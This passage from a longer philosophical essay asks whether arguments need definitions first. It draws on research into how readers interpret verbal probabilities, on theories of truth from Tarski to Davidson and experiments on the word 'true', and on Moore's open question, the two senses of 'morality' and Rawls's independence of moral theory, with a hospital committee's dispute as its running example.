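Kabbach and Herbelot argue that people can coordinate without having the same concepts. They adapt an example about two dog owners. One has only met dogs small enough for a handbag, and doesn't know that any are bigger. The other has only met large working dogs. They tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home, and the conversation goes well.

Their own evidence comes from computer models trained on different collections of texts, which represent each word by the words that appear near it. They found that they could often make two models fit together better by combining parts that did not resemble each other. They conclude that communication depends more on avoiding conflict than on maximising agreement. Computer models are weak evidence about human conversation, but the example of the dog owners is enough to support the point.

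If one owner offered to look after the other's dog in a small flat, the difference would matter, and they would discover it when the dog arrived. The mistake in the smoking survey was worse, because the answers mattered and nothing afterwards exposed it. Kent's board found out only because an official happened to ask.

Duan and Lupyan tested whether people communicate less well when they group things differently. One person saw a word and gave three clues, such as "dark", "wings" and "nocturnal" for "bat", and another person tried to guess the word. The researchers had measured how strongly each person grouped things by kind, such as a train with a motorcycle, instead of by where they occur together, such as a train with a platform. Guessers did better when their partner's grouping habits were similar to their own, but the effect was small and appeared only when the researchers measured those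 habits with artefacts, not with animals. The guessers also couldn't ask questions, as people in a real conversation can.

People do sometimes ask for clarification, and *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which they responded to abstract sentences with more questions and requests for clarification than to concrete ones. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes a 2017 conference session in which the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer divided scientists, finance professionals and policy makers into groups of six to discuss their experiences of risk. After a while, some of them said they couldn't agree on what "risk" and "uncertainty" meant.

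The surgeon is therefore partly right. People are likely to notice a difference in meaning if they can question one another and the difference affects something they are trying to do together. The communication claim is much stronger for surveys, written reports and agreements that everyone is happy to sign.

### Readers and the word "likely"

Kent responded to his discovery by defining the words. He and a colleague drew up a table in which "probable" meant a chance of about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. Some of the staff liked the table enough to stick it on their office walls. Others laughed, and one of a group Kent called the "poets" accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, though he kept pestering his colleagues about it for years.

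The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, later adopted a table of the same sort. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. These are precising definitions of ordinary words, and the panel publishes them. Researchers can also measure whether these definitions have worked, which is hard to do with a definition of "justice".

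Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the readers estimated the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. Some readers had no definitions of the probability words. Others saw the panel's table of definitions and could return to it at any time. The rest saw a range of numbers printed next to the probability word in every sentence.

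A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. For the four main expressions, about 14% of the ranges given by readers with the table fell entirely within the official ranges, compared with about 6% for readers without definitions. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself worked better, but it reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range only from 53% to 41%, so many readers still didn't follow a definition that was in front of them.

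The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people interpreted the panel's words for probability as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning and made them more similar across languages.

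Part of the problem may be the IPCC's definitions. They define "likely" as anything above 66%, so it includes "very likely", which is not how most people talk. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, therefore used the American intelligence agencies' official definitions, whose ranges don't overlap ("likely" means 55% to 80%). Their 924 participants read eight statements from intelligence reports and gave a range and a best estimate for each.

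Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader says 1% to 15%, the two share 10 of the 19 points that they cover between them, so the overlap is 53%. The averages were as follows:

| What readers had | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No definitions | 32% | 59% |
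| A link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Numbers that appeared when they pointed at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers printed beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half the people with the link ever clicked on it, and those who did only opened the table for about two of the eight statements. Laziness doesn't fully explain the low overlap, though, which was only 44% even among people who opened the table at least once.

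Definitions also work better when they stay close to ordinary usage. Budescu and his colleagues asked Americans what the panel's words meant to them in daily life, and used the answers to set new ranges. About 40% of the estimates given by Australian and British readers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's. Changing the definition to suit readers improves communication, but it doesn't help an author who needs a word for a probability above 90%.

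On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect is one that affects fewer than one patient in a thousand. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. A patient who doesn't know the label's definition could overestimate the risk a hundredfold.

Readers who learn one definition of a word may later meet another. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO. Defining a word with a number may also leave its other associations in place. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that when the IPCC calls an outcome "unlikely", readers may doubt the evidence behind the forecast.

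### Where to put a definition

In these experiments, the table was the closest equivalent to Cicero's opening definition. Readers could consult it before they began, but they mostly didn't use it. Definitions made a substantial difference only when they appeared in the sentence where readers needed them.

De Meyer had a similar experience with "risk". He told workshop participants that economists and climate scientists use the word differently, and gave them two coloured lenses to remind them which meaning applied when somebody spoke. He says this worked for about half an hour, but after two hours they had completely forgotten the difference. Apparently listeners slip back as easily as Swartz's authors. De Meyer had more success when he replaced "risk" with "threats", a remedy much like Chalmers's ban. This evidence comes from one trainer's recollections rather than an experiment.

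Letting people ask what a question means may be better still. In 1997 the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared two ways of conducting telephone interviews about housing, work and purchases. Participants answered questions about invented situations, so the researchers knew the right answers under the survey's official definitions. One difficult case was whether a floor lamp counts as household furniture. People answered such cases correctly 28% of the time when interviewers could only read out the questions, and 87% of the time when interviewers could explain the definitions when needed, although the interviews with explanations took much longer.

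None of these researchers compared groups that defined their terms first with groups that began arguing straight away. That comparison would test the chaplain's proposal more directly. Most of the experiments tested readers on their own, who had no reason to resist the definitions and nobody to discuss them with.

The experiments also tested words that were easy to define. Nobody disputes what 90% means, so writers can show readers what they mean by "very likely" by putting a number beside it. If the chaplain wrote "contrary to the duty of honesty" beside every "wrong" in the committee's motion, the surgeon would understand her but still vote against it. "Withholding" is more like "likely", because the nurse can clarify it by writing in the motion that the doctor will say nothing about the second condition until Friday.

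## Whether arguments about facts need a definition of truth

When the hospital committee stopped using the word "wrong", they found they disagreed about a fact. The chaplain thought news of the second condition could change the patient's mind about the operation, and the surgeon thought it couldn't. Someone who believes in defining terms first could now ask what they mean by "true". This demand would apply to many more arguments than the demand to define "wrong", because people present almost everything they say in an argument as true. If they had to define truth first, they could hardly argue about anything.

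Philosophers have four main accounts of truth:

- On the correspondence account, a statement is true if it matches reality. "Tom is at the party" is true if that is where Tom is.
- On the coherence account, a statement is true if it fits together with a certain set of other statements, such as the axioms of arithmetic or a body of well-tested beliefs.
- On the pragmatic account, a statement is true, roughly, if it is useful to believe.
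- On the deflationary account, there is very little to explain. Calling a statement true does hardly more than repeat it.

Each of these accounts has a well-known difficulty. If truth is a match with reality, it isn't obvious which part of reality "3 plus 2 equals 5" matches. Usefulness doesn't guarantee truth, since a patient may recover faster for believing, falsely, that an operation carries no risk. Bertrand Russell argued against the coherence account in 1910 that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" is false but could belong to a coherent set of statements, as in a good novel. Wyatt and Ulatowski explain in *Looking across languages* that a coherence theorist can answer that the sentence conflicts with things we know to be true, but Russell thought this answer relied on the ordinary sense of "true", which the theory was supposed to explain.

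The surgeon and the chaplain could hold any of these accounts, and they would still find out about the patient by asking the patient.

### Taking "true" out of an argument

Most discussions of truth make use of sentences like this one:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The statement "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" has content, although it looks empty, because its left side is about a sentence and its right side is about snow. This is easier to see when the sentence is in another language, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The general pattern, or schema, is "S is true if and only if p", where S names a sentence and p is that sentence or a translation of it.

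Under the schema, people can drop the word "true" from most arguments. A nurse who says it is true that the patient signed the consent form could just say that the patient signed it. A colleague who doubted either statement would check the form.

Most people seem to treat saying something and saying that it is true as equivalent. Asay, in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth*, describes a 1953 study in which the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess asked 129 Oslo students whether pairs of sentences made the same assertion. They were to answer yes if they could not imagine any circumstances in which they would accept one and reject the other. Of those who answered, 87% thought that "There is at least one copy of the Bible in the University Library" made the same assertion with "It is true that" in front. But 84% said the same about adding "It is perfectly certain that", and hardly anyone thinks that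 "true" and "certain" mean the same. Asay suggests that the students were judging when they would be entitled to say each sentence. Two sentences can be appropriate to say in the same circumstances without having the same meaning, and an argument about whether the library has a Bible requires only that they be appropriate in the same circumstances.

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1918 that people cannot use a definition of truth to find out whether something is true. Suppose that truth is correspondence with reality, and a nurse wants to find out whether it is true that a patient signed a form. She must find out whether the statement that the patient signed corresponds with reality. But then she must find out whether it is true that it corresponds, and so on. One can reply that the regress is harmless because a single look at the form answers all the questions at once, but then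 she could have looked at the form without the definition.

Sometimes "true" can't simply be dropped. A juror who says "Everything the witness said is true" may have forgotten half of it. To say the same thing without "true", the juror would need an endless list: if the witness said that the car was red, the car was red; if the witness said that the car was blue, the car was blue; and so on for everything a witness could say. The word is extremely useful here. But the juror can still reason with it and leave it undefined:

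1. Everything the witness said is true.
2. The witness said that the car was red.
3. So it is true that the car was red.
4. So the car was red.

The last step uses only the schema, so a juror who thinks truth is correspondence and one who thinks it is coherence can both take it.

### What Tarski defined and what he proved

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski used the schema to test definitions of truth. He required a definition of truth for a language to imply the right instance of the schema for every sentence in it. Glanzberg, in *The Concept of Truth*, points out that this is easy for a language with finitely many sentences, because the definition can just list the instances. Most languages have infinitely many, so Tarski worked up from their parts. For a small piece of German, the rules might be:

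- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white.
- A sentence made of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate.
- "A und B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
- "Nicht A" is true if and only if A is not true.

The first three rules imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Because one can apply the last two rules repeatedly, a short list of rules covers infinitely many sentences. Tarski's full method also handles words like "every" and "some".

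A definition of this kind works for only one language at a time, so the rules above don't show how to apply "true" to a Norwegian sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* says that Tarski's theory picks out the true sentences of a language without explaining what truth is.

Tarski also proved that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences. The proof uses a version of the ancient liar paradox:

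1. Suppose that a language has a predicate "true" that satisfies the schema for all of the language's own sentences.
2. If the language is rich enough to describe its own sentences, one can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true". In arithmetic, this takes some ingenuity and a code that gives every sentence a number.
3. By the schema, L is true if and only if L.
4. By the way L was constructed, L if and only if L is not true.
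5. So L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction.
6. So the language has no such predicate, and therefore cannot define one.

A richer language can define truth for the first one, but it would take a third language to define truth for the second.

The theorem applies to formal languages with exact rules and ordinary logic. English contains the word "true", and its speakers can write "This sentence is not true", so either the schema fails for some English sentences or ordinary logic does. Logicians have developed both options. None of this casts doubt on "Snow is white" or "The patient signed the form", which don't mention truth.

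The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that the paradox can arise in ordinary testimony. Suppose one witness says only "What the other witness says is not true", and the other says only "What the first witness says is true". If the first is right, the second is wrong, so the first is wrong. If the first is wrong, the second is right, so the first is right. A judge would respond by asking the witnesses what they saw. Defining "true" would not help, because any definition that met Tarski's standard would imply the schema that produces the paradox.

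### Davidson's case against defining truth

Davidson (1996), in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, calls it a "freshman fallacy" to demand definitions before saying anything further. He begins with the *Euthyphro* and the long record of failed definitions, and notices an odd habit among philosophers. When they are trying to define knowledge, they worry about justification and treat truth and belief as clear enough to use. When truth is the topic, it becomes deeply puzzling. His argument runs roughly like this:

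1. Truth, belief, knowledge, cause and action are among the most elementary concepts people have. Without them, we might have no concepts at all.
2. A revealing definition explains a concept in terms of simpler or clearer ones.
3. No concepts are simpler or clearer than these.
4. So nobody should expect a revealing definition of truth.

The third step is the weak one, because a concept can be indispensable and still definable. "Or" is about as elementary as a word can be, but logicians can define "A or B" as "it is not the case that both A and B are false". Davidson could answer that "not" and "both" are no more basic than "or", so this definition doesn't explain "or" in more basic terms. That seems right, but it limits his conclusion to definitions that do use more basic terms, and his case against those relies heavily on the failure of past attempts.

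Davidson thought that people could explain an undefined concept such as truth by tracing its connections to other concepts. His model was the British philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on degrees of belief. Nobody can directly observe how strongly someone believes that it will rain. But suppose someone wants £10 and doesn't care about the weather for its own sake. If they have no preference between getting the money if it rains and getting it if it doesn't, they presumably think that rain is as likely as not. Ramsey showed how to work out a person's beliefs and desires together from a consistent pattern of such choices.

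Davidson wanted to treat truth in the same way. If German speakers say "Schnee ist weiss" when looking at fresh snow, that is some evidence that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white. People's actions provide more evidence. Suppose a nurse sincerely says "The patient has just eaten", wants the anaesthetic to be safe, and then wheels the patient straight into the operating theatre. Her colleagues would wonder what she believed, wanted or meant. Davidson held that we cannot understand meaning, belief or action without the concept of truth, and that its connections to them give the concept its content.

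Deflationists think that this overcomplicates a simple word. The British philosopher Paul Horwich holds that people fully grasp truth if they accept the instances of "The proposition that p is true if and only if p", apart from the paradoxical ones. A deflationist can explain the connection with action without a deeper theory. If the nurse believes that the floor is dry and walks across it, she will stay upright if it is dry, and if she believes that the lift is working and takes it, she will get upstairs if it is working. "True beliefs help people get what they want" sums up an endless list of such cases, just as the juror's remark summed up the testimony.

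The connection between truth and meaning is harder to dismiss. Davidson holds that anyone who knows what a sentence means knows what would make it true. Horwich replies that understanding a sentence is knowing its proper use. But he allows that a sentence may have to be true to be used properly, and Davidson objects that people would then need the concept of truth before they could understand the sentence. Davidson admitted that other leading philosophers, including Putnam, thought meaning could be explained without that concept.

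People can argue about facts without waiting for philosophers to settle the debate about truth, because neither Horwich nor Davidson thinks that they need a definition first. Horwich says that he can't give an explicit definition, and Davidson thinks that it is a mistake to look for one.

### What non-philosophers mean by "true"

*"Truth" as Conceived by Those Who Are Not Professional Philosophers* (Naess, 1938) reported interviews with about 300 people. Philosophers of the day often made confident claims about the ordinary person's idea of truth, and Naess suspected that at best they had asked their wives or assistants. His interviewers asked people for examples of truths, what all true things had in common, and whether truth was absolute. With few exceptions, people aged 13 or over gave accounts of truth much like the philosophers' own. Every philosophical theory of truth had supporters,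 but none had a majority.

Naess concluded that people do not all mean the same by "true". Asay replies that Naess had found different theories of truth, which people can hold about a single shared concept. If each theory came with its own concept, philosophers with rival theories would never have disagreed with each other. Naess also mentioned that he had never heard a non-philosopher offer anything like a definition of truth without being pressed for one, though his subjects had presumably been distinguishing truths from falsehoods all their lives.

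More recent experiments have asked people to apply the word "true" instead of defining it. In *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, Reuter and Brun (2022) told participants about Maria, a watch collector who says that she has a Rolex in her safe. She bought it years ago and has no reason to think it is gone, but a burglar has taken it. Participants then had to say whether her answer was true or false. Of the 91 people who read this story or a similar one about a party, nearly 60% said "true", though philosophers would expect almost everyone to say "false".

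Some of the people who called Maria's answer true may have meant only that she was being truthful. To check, Reuter and Brun ran a later study in which they first asked some people whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge, and then whether her answer was true. Even then, 51% said "true", compared with 71% of those who weren't asked the extra question. The groups were small, and the difference could be due to chance.

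The wording of the question turned out to matter far more. Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, used a story in which Maria says that Tom is at a party because he told her he would be, but he has changed his plans. Other participants read a similar story about a man who was supposed to be in Boston. Each of the 435 people in the analysis answered one of six questions:

| Question | Share who said "yes" |
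| --- | --- |
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement in quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

The analysis left out anyone who got the facts of the story wrong, so everyone included knew where Tom was not. Of those who said "yes", 76% reported putting themselves in the speaker's place, compared with 16% of those who said "no".

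The same person can also apply "true" differently from one topic to another. In Reuter's *The Ambiguity of 'True' in English, German, and Chinese*, each English speaker judged two mistaken answers, one about an everyday matter and one about science. Of the 159 participants, 47% called Maria's answer about Tom true, but only 13% said the same of a student's answer about the chemical formula of sugar, which she had got from her father. Fifty-eight participants called the everyday answer true and the scientific one false. German and Mandarin speakers showed a similar gap.

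Reuter and Brun take such results as evidence that "true" is ambiguous between "matches the facts" and "fits what the speaker believed". Ricciardi and Reuter leave open several other explanations, such as people adding "from her point of view" when a question mentions the speaker. On any of these explanations, two people arguing about whether Maria's answer was true may be having a verbal dispute, and Chalmers's ban would end it. They can say instead that Tom was not at the party and that Maria had good reason to think he was. Reuter and Brun similarly advise asking whether something is a fact or fits what somebody believed.

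The 3% is reassuring for people arguing about Tom, but the ambiguity matters more in an inquiry into what somebody said. If the committee later asks whether the doctor's report was true, it should make clear whether it is checking the report or judging the doctor.

### "True for me"

Reuter and Brun found "true for you" 171 times in a large collection of American English, and "correct for you" only 10 times. People use "true for" in several ways. Someone who says "Coffee keeps people awake, but that's not true for me" means that coffee doesn't keep them awake. "It's true for her that the earth is flat" usually means that she believes it. A patient who says "The operation is too risky, at least that's true for me" may accept every figure the surgeon quotes but be less willing to take the chance.

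In each case the listener needs to know which claim the speaker is making, and can find out by asking the speaker to restate it without the word "true". The exception is a speaker who insists that the earth really is flat for her and round for everybody else, and that there is no further question about its shape. She is proposing a theory of truth, so her listeners can reasonably ask her to explain it. They can still use photographs to check the earth's shape without first defining truth themselves.

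### True but misleading

Suppose the patient asks how the pre-operative test went, and the doctor says, "It found nothing that would stop us operating on Thursday." This may be true, but the patient will probably conclude that the test found nothing serious. The surgeon might defend the answer because every word is true. The chaplain could agree that it is, but would still call the answer dishonest.

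The US Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1973. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it left out his personal account in Geneva, which he had held for nearly five years. He was convicted under a perjury law that covered a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true". The Court overturned the conviction without relying on a theory of truth. It held that the law did not cover a literally true answer, even an evasive one, and that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

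A definition of truth would not help someone who disagrees with that decision to show that it was mistaken, because Bronston's answer matched reality. The dispute was over what witnesses owe the court beyond true statements. The chaplain and the surgeon disagree in the same way about what doctors owe patients.

### Claims that nobody could check

Julius Caesar either sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon or he didn't, and nobody will ever know which. Accounts of truth give different answers here. One of the two claims is true if truth is a match with reality, but perhaps neither is if truth is what people could establish under ideal conditions. In 1959 the British philosopher Michael Dummett gave a harder example, asking whether Jones, an imagined man who died without ever facing danger, was brave. Some people feel there must be an answer, while others think nothing in the world could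 make either answer true.

An account of truth might settle whether the question about Jones has an answer, but it would not supply the answer. People who have to act usually have too little evidence, and a rule for acting without it helps them. Courts have such rules, so if nobody can show who started a fight, the judge does not need to decide whether there is a truth about it, because the law determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient.

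In mathematics, though, an account of truth can change which arguments people accept. Here is a short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If it is rational, that is the example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

Either way, there is an example. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. They reject this argument because it assumes that the first number is either rational or irrational without proving which. They accept the conclusion, because other proofs produce a definite example, but they do without some theorems that most mathematicians use. Intuitionists and other mathematicians have disagreed about what truth is for about a century, but they can still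 check each other's work, as long as each proof makes clear whether it relies on the disputed step.

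## Whether moral decisions need a definition of morality

Suppose the doctor asks, and the patient says that no test result would make them cancel the operation. Then the surgeon was right about the facts. The chaplain may still think that waiting is wrong, and since further facts about the patient are unlikely to change her mind, she can again ask for a definition of "wrong". Moore would have told her that the most basic word in ethics, "good", cannot be defined.

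### Moore's open question

Moore defended this view by testing definitions of "good". If "good" means "pleasant", then people who ask whether pleasure is good are only asking whether pleasure is pleasant, and they plainly aren't. In *Principia Ethica* (Moore 1903), he also considered a subtler proposal, that good things are the things we desire to desire. He tested it by asking, for any thing A, whether it is good to desire to desire A. Under the definition, this means "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?" Moore thought nobody who asked the first question had anything so complicated in mind.

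Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. If "good" means the same as "N", then "Is N good?" is not a significant question.
2. For every natural or metaphysical property N that anyone proposes, "Is N good?" is a significant question.
3. So no such property gives the definition of "good".
4. If no such property does, then either "good" stands for something simple and indefinable or it means nothing at all.
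5. "Good" means something.
6. So "good" stands for something simple and indefinable.

A natural property is roughly one that scientists, including psychologists, study. A metaphysical property concerns something beyond the senses, such as the will of God. Expressivists have an obvious objection to step 4, since they think "good" has a meaning without standing for anything, but most of the debate has been about the first two steps.

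In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena objected that step 2 assumes the conclusion. A question is significant, in the sense Moore needs, if the meanings of its words leave the answer open. Someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will say that the meanings settle whether pleasure is good. Moore can insist on step 2 only if he already knows that this person is wrong about the meaning, which is what he set out to prove.

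Moore could reply that the question at least seems open to everyone who understands it. That is hard to deny, but step 1 then becomes doubtful, because a correct definition need not be obvious. A mathematician in 1800 understood "approaches" well enough to use it every day, but could still have wondered whether a function that met Weierstrass's condition was approaching a limit. If every correct definition were obvious, nobody could learn anything from one, a problem philosophers call the paradox of analysis.

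In the same example, the question stopped seeming open once mathematicians had worked with the new definition for a while. Moore's defenders answer that this doesn't seem to happen with "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the reply that even people who agree that only pleasure is good never come to hear "pleasure is good" as a mere explanation of the word, and can still imagine somebody disputing it. But Sinclair points out that philosophers who defend the argument in this form admit it creates only a presumption, since people may be under an illusion about what ethical words mean.

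Since the 1970s, many critics, including Boyd, have made a different objection, that goodness might be a natural property even if no word for that property means "good", just as water is H₂O even though "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Derek Parfit replied that the meaning of "water" leaves a gap for chemists to fill, because being water is having whatever property explains how the stuff in lakes behaves, but that the meaning of "good" leaves no such gap. If the critics are right, the real definition that the chaplain wants could exist, but she couldn't find it just by thinking about the word, and finding it might take as long as it took chemists to discover that water is H₂O.

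Philosophers still disagree about the argument. Moore later called what he had written on the subject "a mass of confusions", though he thought it contained something true and important. By then Bertrand Russell had turned the test against him. In 1903 Moore had defined what people ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. Russell pointed out that somebody who says people ought to do what will produce the most good does not just mean that what will produce the most good will produce the most good, and Moore gave up the definition.

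### Moore's case for starting without a definition

Moore also advised people to begin ethics without a definition of "good", and this advice is useful even if his argument fails. His example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* is Jeremy Bentham, who seemed to define "right" as "conducive to the general happiness". Bentham also announced, as the fundamental principle of his system, that the general happiness is the right end of human action. The definition makes the principle automatically true but useless, because someone who wonders why they should care about the general happiness learns only how Bentham uses a word. The logician Arthur Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thought that Moore had shown some of his opponents to be inconsistent in this way but had not disproved their view of goodness.

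Moore also thought that definitions make people worse at arguing. In his view, someone who is sure that "good" must mean one particular thing will misunderstand opponents, or cut them short by saying that "the very meaning of the word decides it". People have to investigate first if they think that anything might turn out to be good. This is a testable claim about psychology, but Moore gave no evidence for it.

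In his preface, Moore blames most disagreements in ethics on people trying to answer a question before finding out exactly which question it is. This seems similar to the chaplain's view, but people can find out which question they are asking without defining its main word. The committee did so when it banned the word "wrong" and discovered that its members disagreed about the patient.

If the chaplain proposed a definition of "wrong", Frankena's objection would partly protect her, because the surgeon couldn't refute her just by saying that the question still feels open to him. But to persuade him, she would have to show that her definition gives the right answers in cases where they already agree. If she can do that, she could probably have argued from those cases without the definition.

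### Two meanings of "morality"

"Morality" also has an ordinary ambiguity that people can quickly clear up. The philosophers Bernard and Joshua Gert distinguish a descriptive sense, in which a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group accepts, from a normative sense, in which morality is roughly the code that people ought to follow. A historian can describe the morality of a slave-owning town in the descriptive sense without approving of it, while an abolitionist who called the same town immoral was using the normative sense.

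Arguments go wrong when the word changes its sense halfway through. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When other researchers used the same questionnaire in the late 1970s, 97% of doctors preferred to tell. Somebody might argue from the first survey as follows:

1. In 1961, morality allowed American doctors to hide a diagnosis of cancer.
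2. People who do only what morality allows do nothing wrong.
3. So American doctors who hid a diagnosis of cancer in 1961 did nothing wrong.

No single meaning of "morality" supports both premises. If it means the code that doctors accepted, the survey supports the first premise, but the second is very doubtful, because the code of many slave owners allowed them to sell children. If it means the code that people ought to follow, the second premise is close to a truism, but a survey of doctors' preferences doesn't establish the first.

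A relativist could accept the second premise in the descriptive sense, since some relativists think that people ought to follow their own society's code. But that is a substantial moral claim that a relativist has to defend. The conclusion might also be true for another reason, perhaps because doctors in 1961 could do so little for many of these patients.

A reader can find the mistake without a real definition of morality. Writing "the code that doctors accepted" in the first premise and "the code that people ought to follow" in the second shows that the premises don't connect. The surgeon would make the same mistake by arguing that waiting must be acceptable because the American Medical Association's code lets doctors spread out bad news. The code is some evidence that waiting is acceptable, since its writers had thought about such cases, but they could have been wrong.

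### Ethics without metaethics

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true, rather than which acts are right. If people had to settle metaethics before making moral decisions, the committee could not advise the doctor until it knew whether Boyd or the expressivists were right.

In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that much of ethics can proceed without first defining morality. He separated moral theory, the study of whole moral outlooks such as utilitarianism and Kant's, from the rest of moral philosophy. People can develop and compare these outlooks by a method he called reflective equilibrium. They begin with judgments they hold firmly after reflection, such as that it is wrong to operate on a patient for a bet, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a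 judgment, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and continue until the two fit together. Throughout, they set aside whether there are objective moral truths.

Rawls rejected the idea that some other branch of philosophy has to come before moral theory. He thought the dependence mostly runs the other way. Philosophers made progress on meaning because logicians from Frege to Gödel had worked out the structure of logic, and he expected them likewise to make progress on moral truth only after they understood the structure of moral outlooks much better. This resembles Kant's view that definitions belong at the end of a philosophical inquiry.

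Peter Singer objected in 1974 that under Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, the validity of a moral theory depends on whose judgments people test it against. A surgeon and a chaplain could each bring their principles and judgments into equilibrium and still disagree. Neither this method nor a definition of morality guarantees that they will reach the same answer.

A better objection to Rawls is that what people think moral claims are can change how much weight they should give to the evidence. Disagreement is the clearest case. Suppose three committee members are each right about moral questions 80% of the time, judge independently, and begin with no leaning either way. Two think that waiting is wrong and one thinks that it isn't. If there is a fact that all three are trying to get right, the odds that waiting is wrong are:

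(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) : (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 : 1

Even the third member should then think the others are 80% likely to be right. But if "waiting is wrong" means only "I disapprove of waiting", all three have told the truth about themselves and nobody has a mistake to correct. If it means "our society's code forbids waiting", an opinion poll would be better evidence than the three members' opinions.

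Intuitions raise a similar problem. In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution shaped people's moral intuitions by favouring those that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these intuitions matched moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. No such coincidence is needed if moral truths depend on what people value, so the nurse's conviction that it is wrong to lie to the patient would deserve more trust on that account of morality.

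These arguments show that metaethics can matter to ethics, but it would matter less to the committee than they suggest. Street's argument applies to nearly every moral intuition, including the one about operating for a bet, so it gives the members no reason to favour waiting over telling. As for the 80%, nobody has a way of scoring moral judgments, so even a member who was certain that moral facts exist couldn't do the calculation. Some expressivists also think that people can have good reason to doubt an attitude when sensible colleagues reject it, which narrows the difference between the accounts.

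People can also find out, without any metaethics, that an intuition is unreliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that professional philosophers gave different verdicts on moral puzzles depending on the order in which they read them, much as other people do. If a committee member approves of a doctor's conduct when it is described as "telling the patient in stages" but condemns the same conduct when it is described as "three days' silence", that member's intuition is unreliable on any account of what "wrong" means.

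### What lay people think moral claims are

If moral argument depended on a shared metaethics, people who argue about morality should at least treat moral claims consistently. In a 2011 study, the philosopher Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues gave American students a story about a man who tests his new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In the story, one person thinks the stabbing is morally wrong and another thinks it is permissible. The students rated their agreement that at least one of the two must be mistaken, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

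The average was about 5.4 when the second judge was a classmate, about 4.4 when he came from an isolated warrior tribe with very different values, and about 3.2 when he was an extraterrestrial whose species cares only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe.

The students mostly treated the claim as objective when they compared two people like themselves, but much less so when they compared a person with an alien. This casts some doubt on the Moral Twin Earth argument, which relies on the intuition that we would disagree with people on another planet, though those people are far more like us than the study's pentagon-loving aliens are. Some students may also have doubted that the alien makes moral judgments at all. The study doesn't show whether moral claims are objective. But the students presumably argue about right and wrong as much as anyone else, and they seem to do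 so without a settled view of what they are arguing about.

The AI company Anthropic takes a position close to Rawls's in *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic 2026), its account of the values it wants its Claude models to have. It writes that humans and AIs can both be reasonable about ethics before they have defined words such as "goodness" and "virtue" or worked out what, if anything, these words refer to. When Anthropic uses an ethical word without explaining it, it generally intends the word's normal meaning in that context. It does not want Claude to delay decisions to clarify these meanings further, though it accepts that metaethical questions bear on ethical ones. This position expresses the company's hopes and is not evidence that the approach works.

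### Agreeing on human rights without agreeing why

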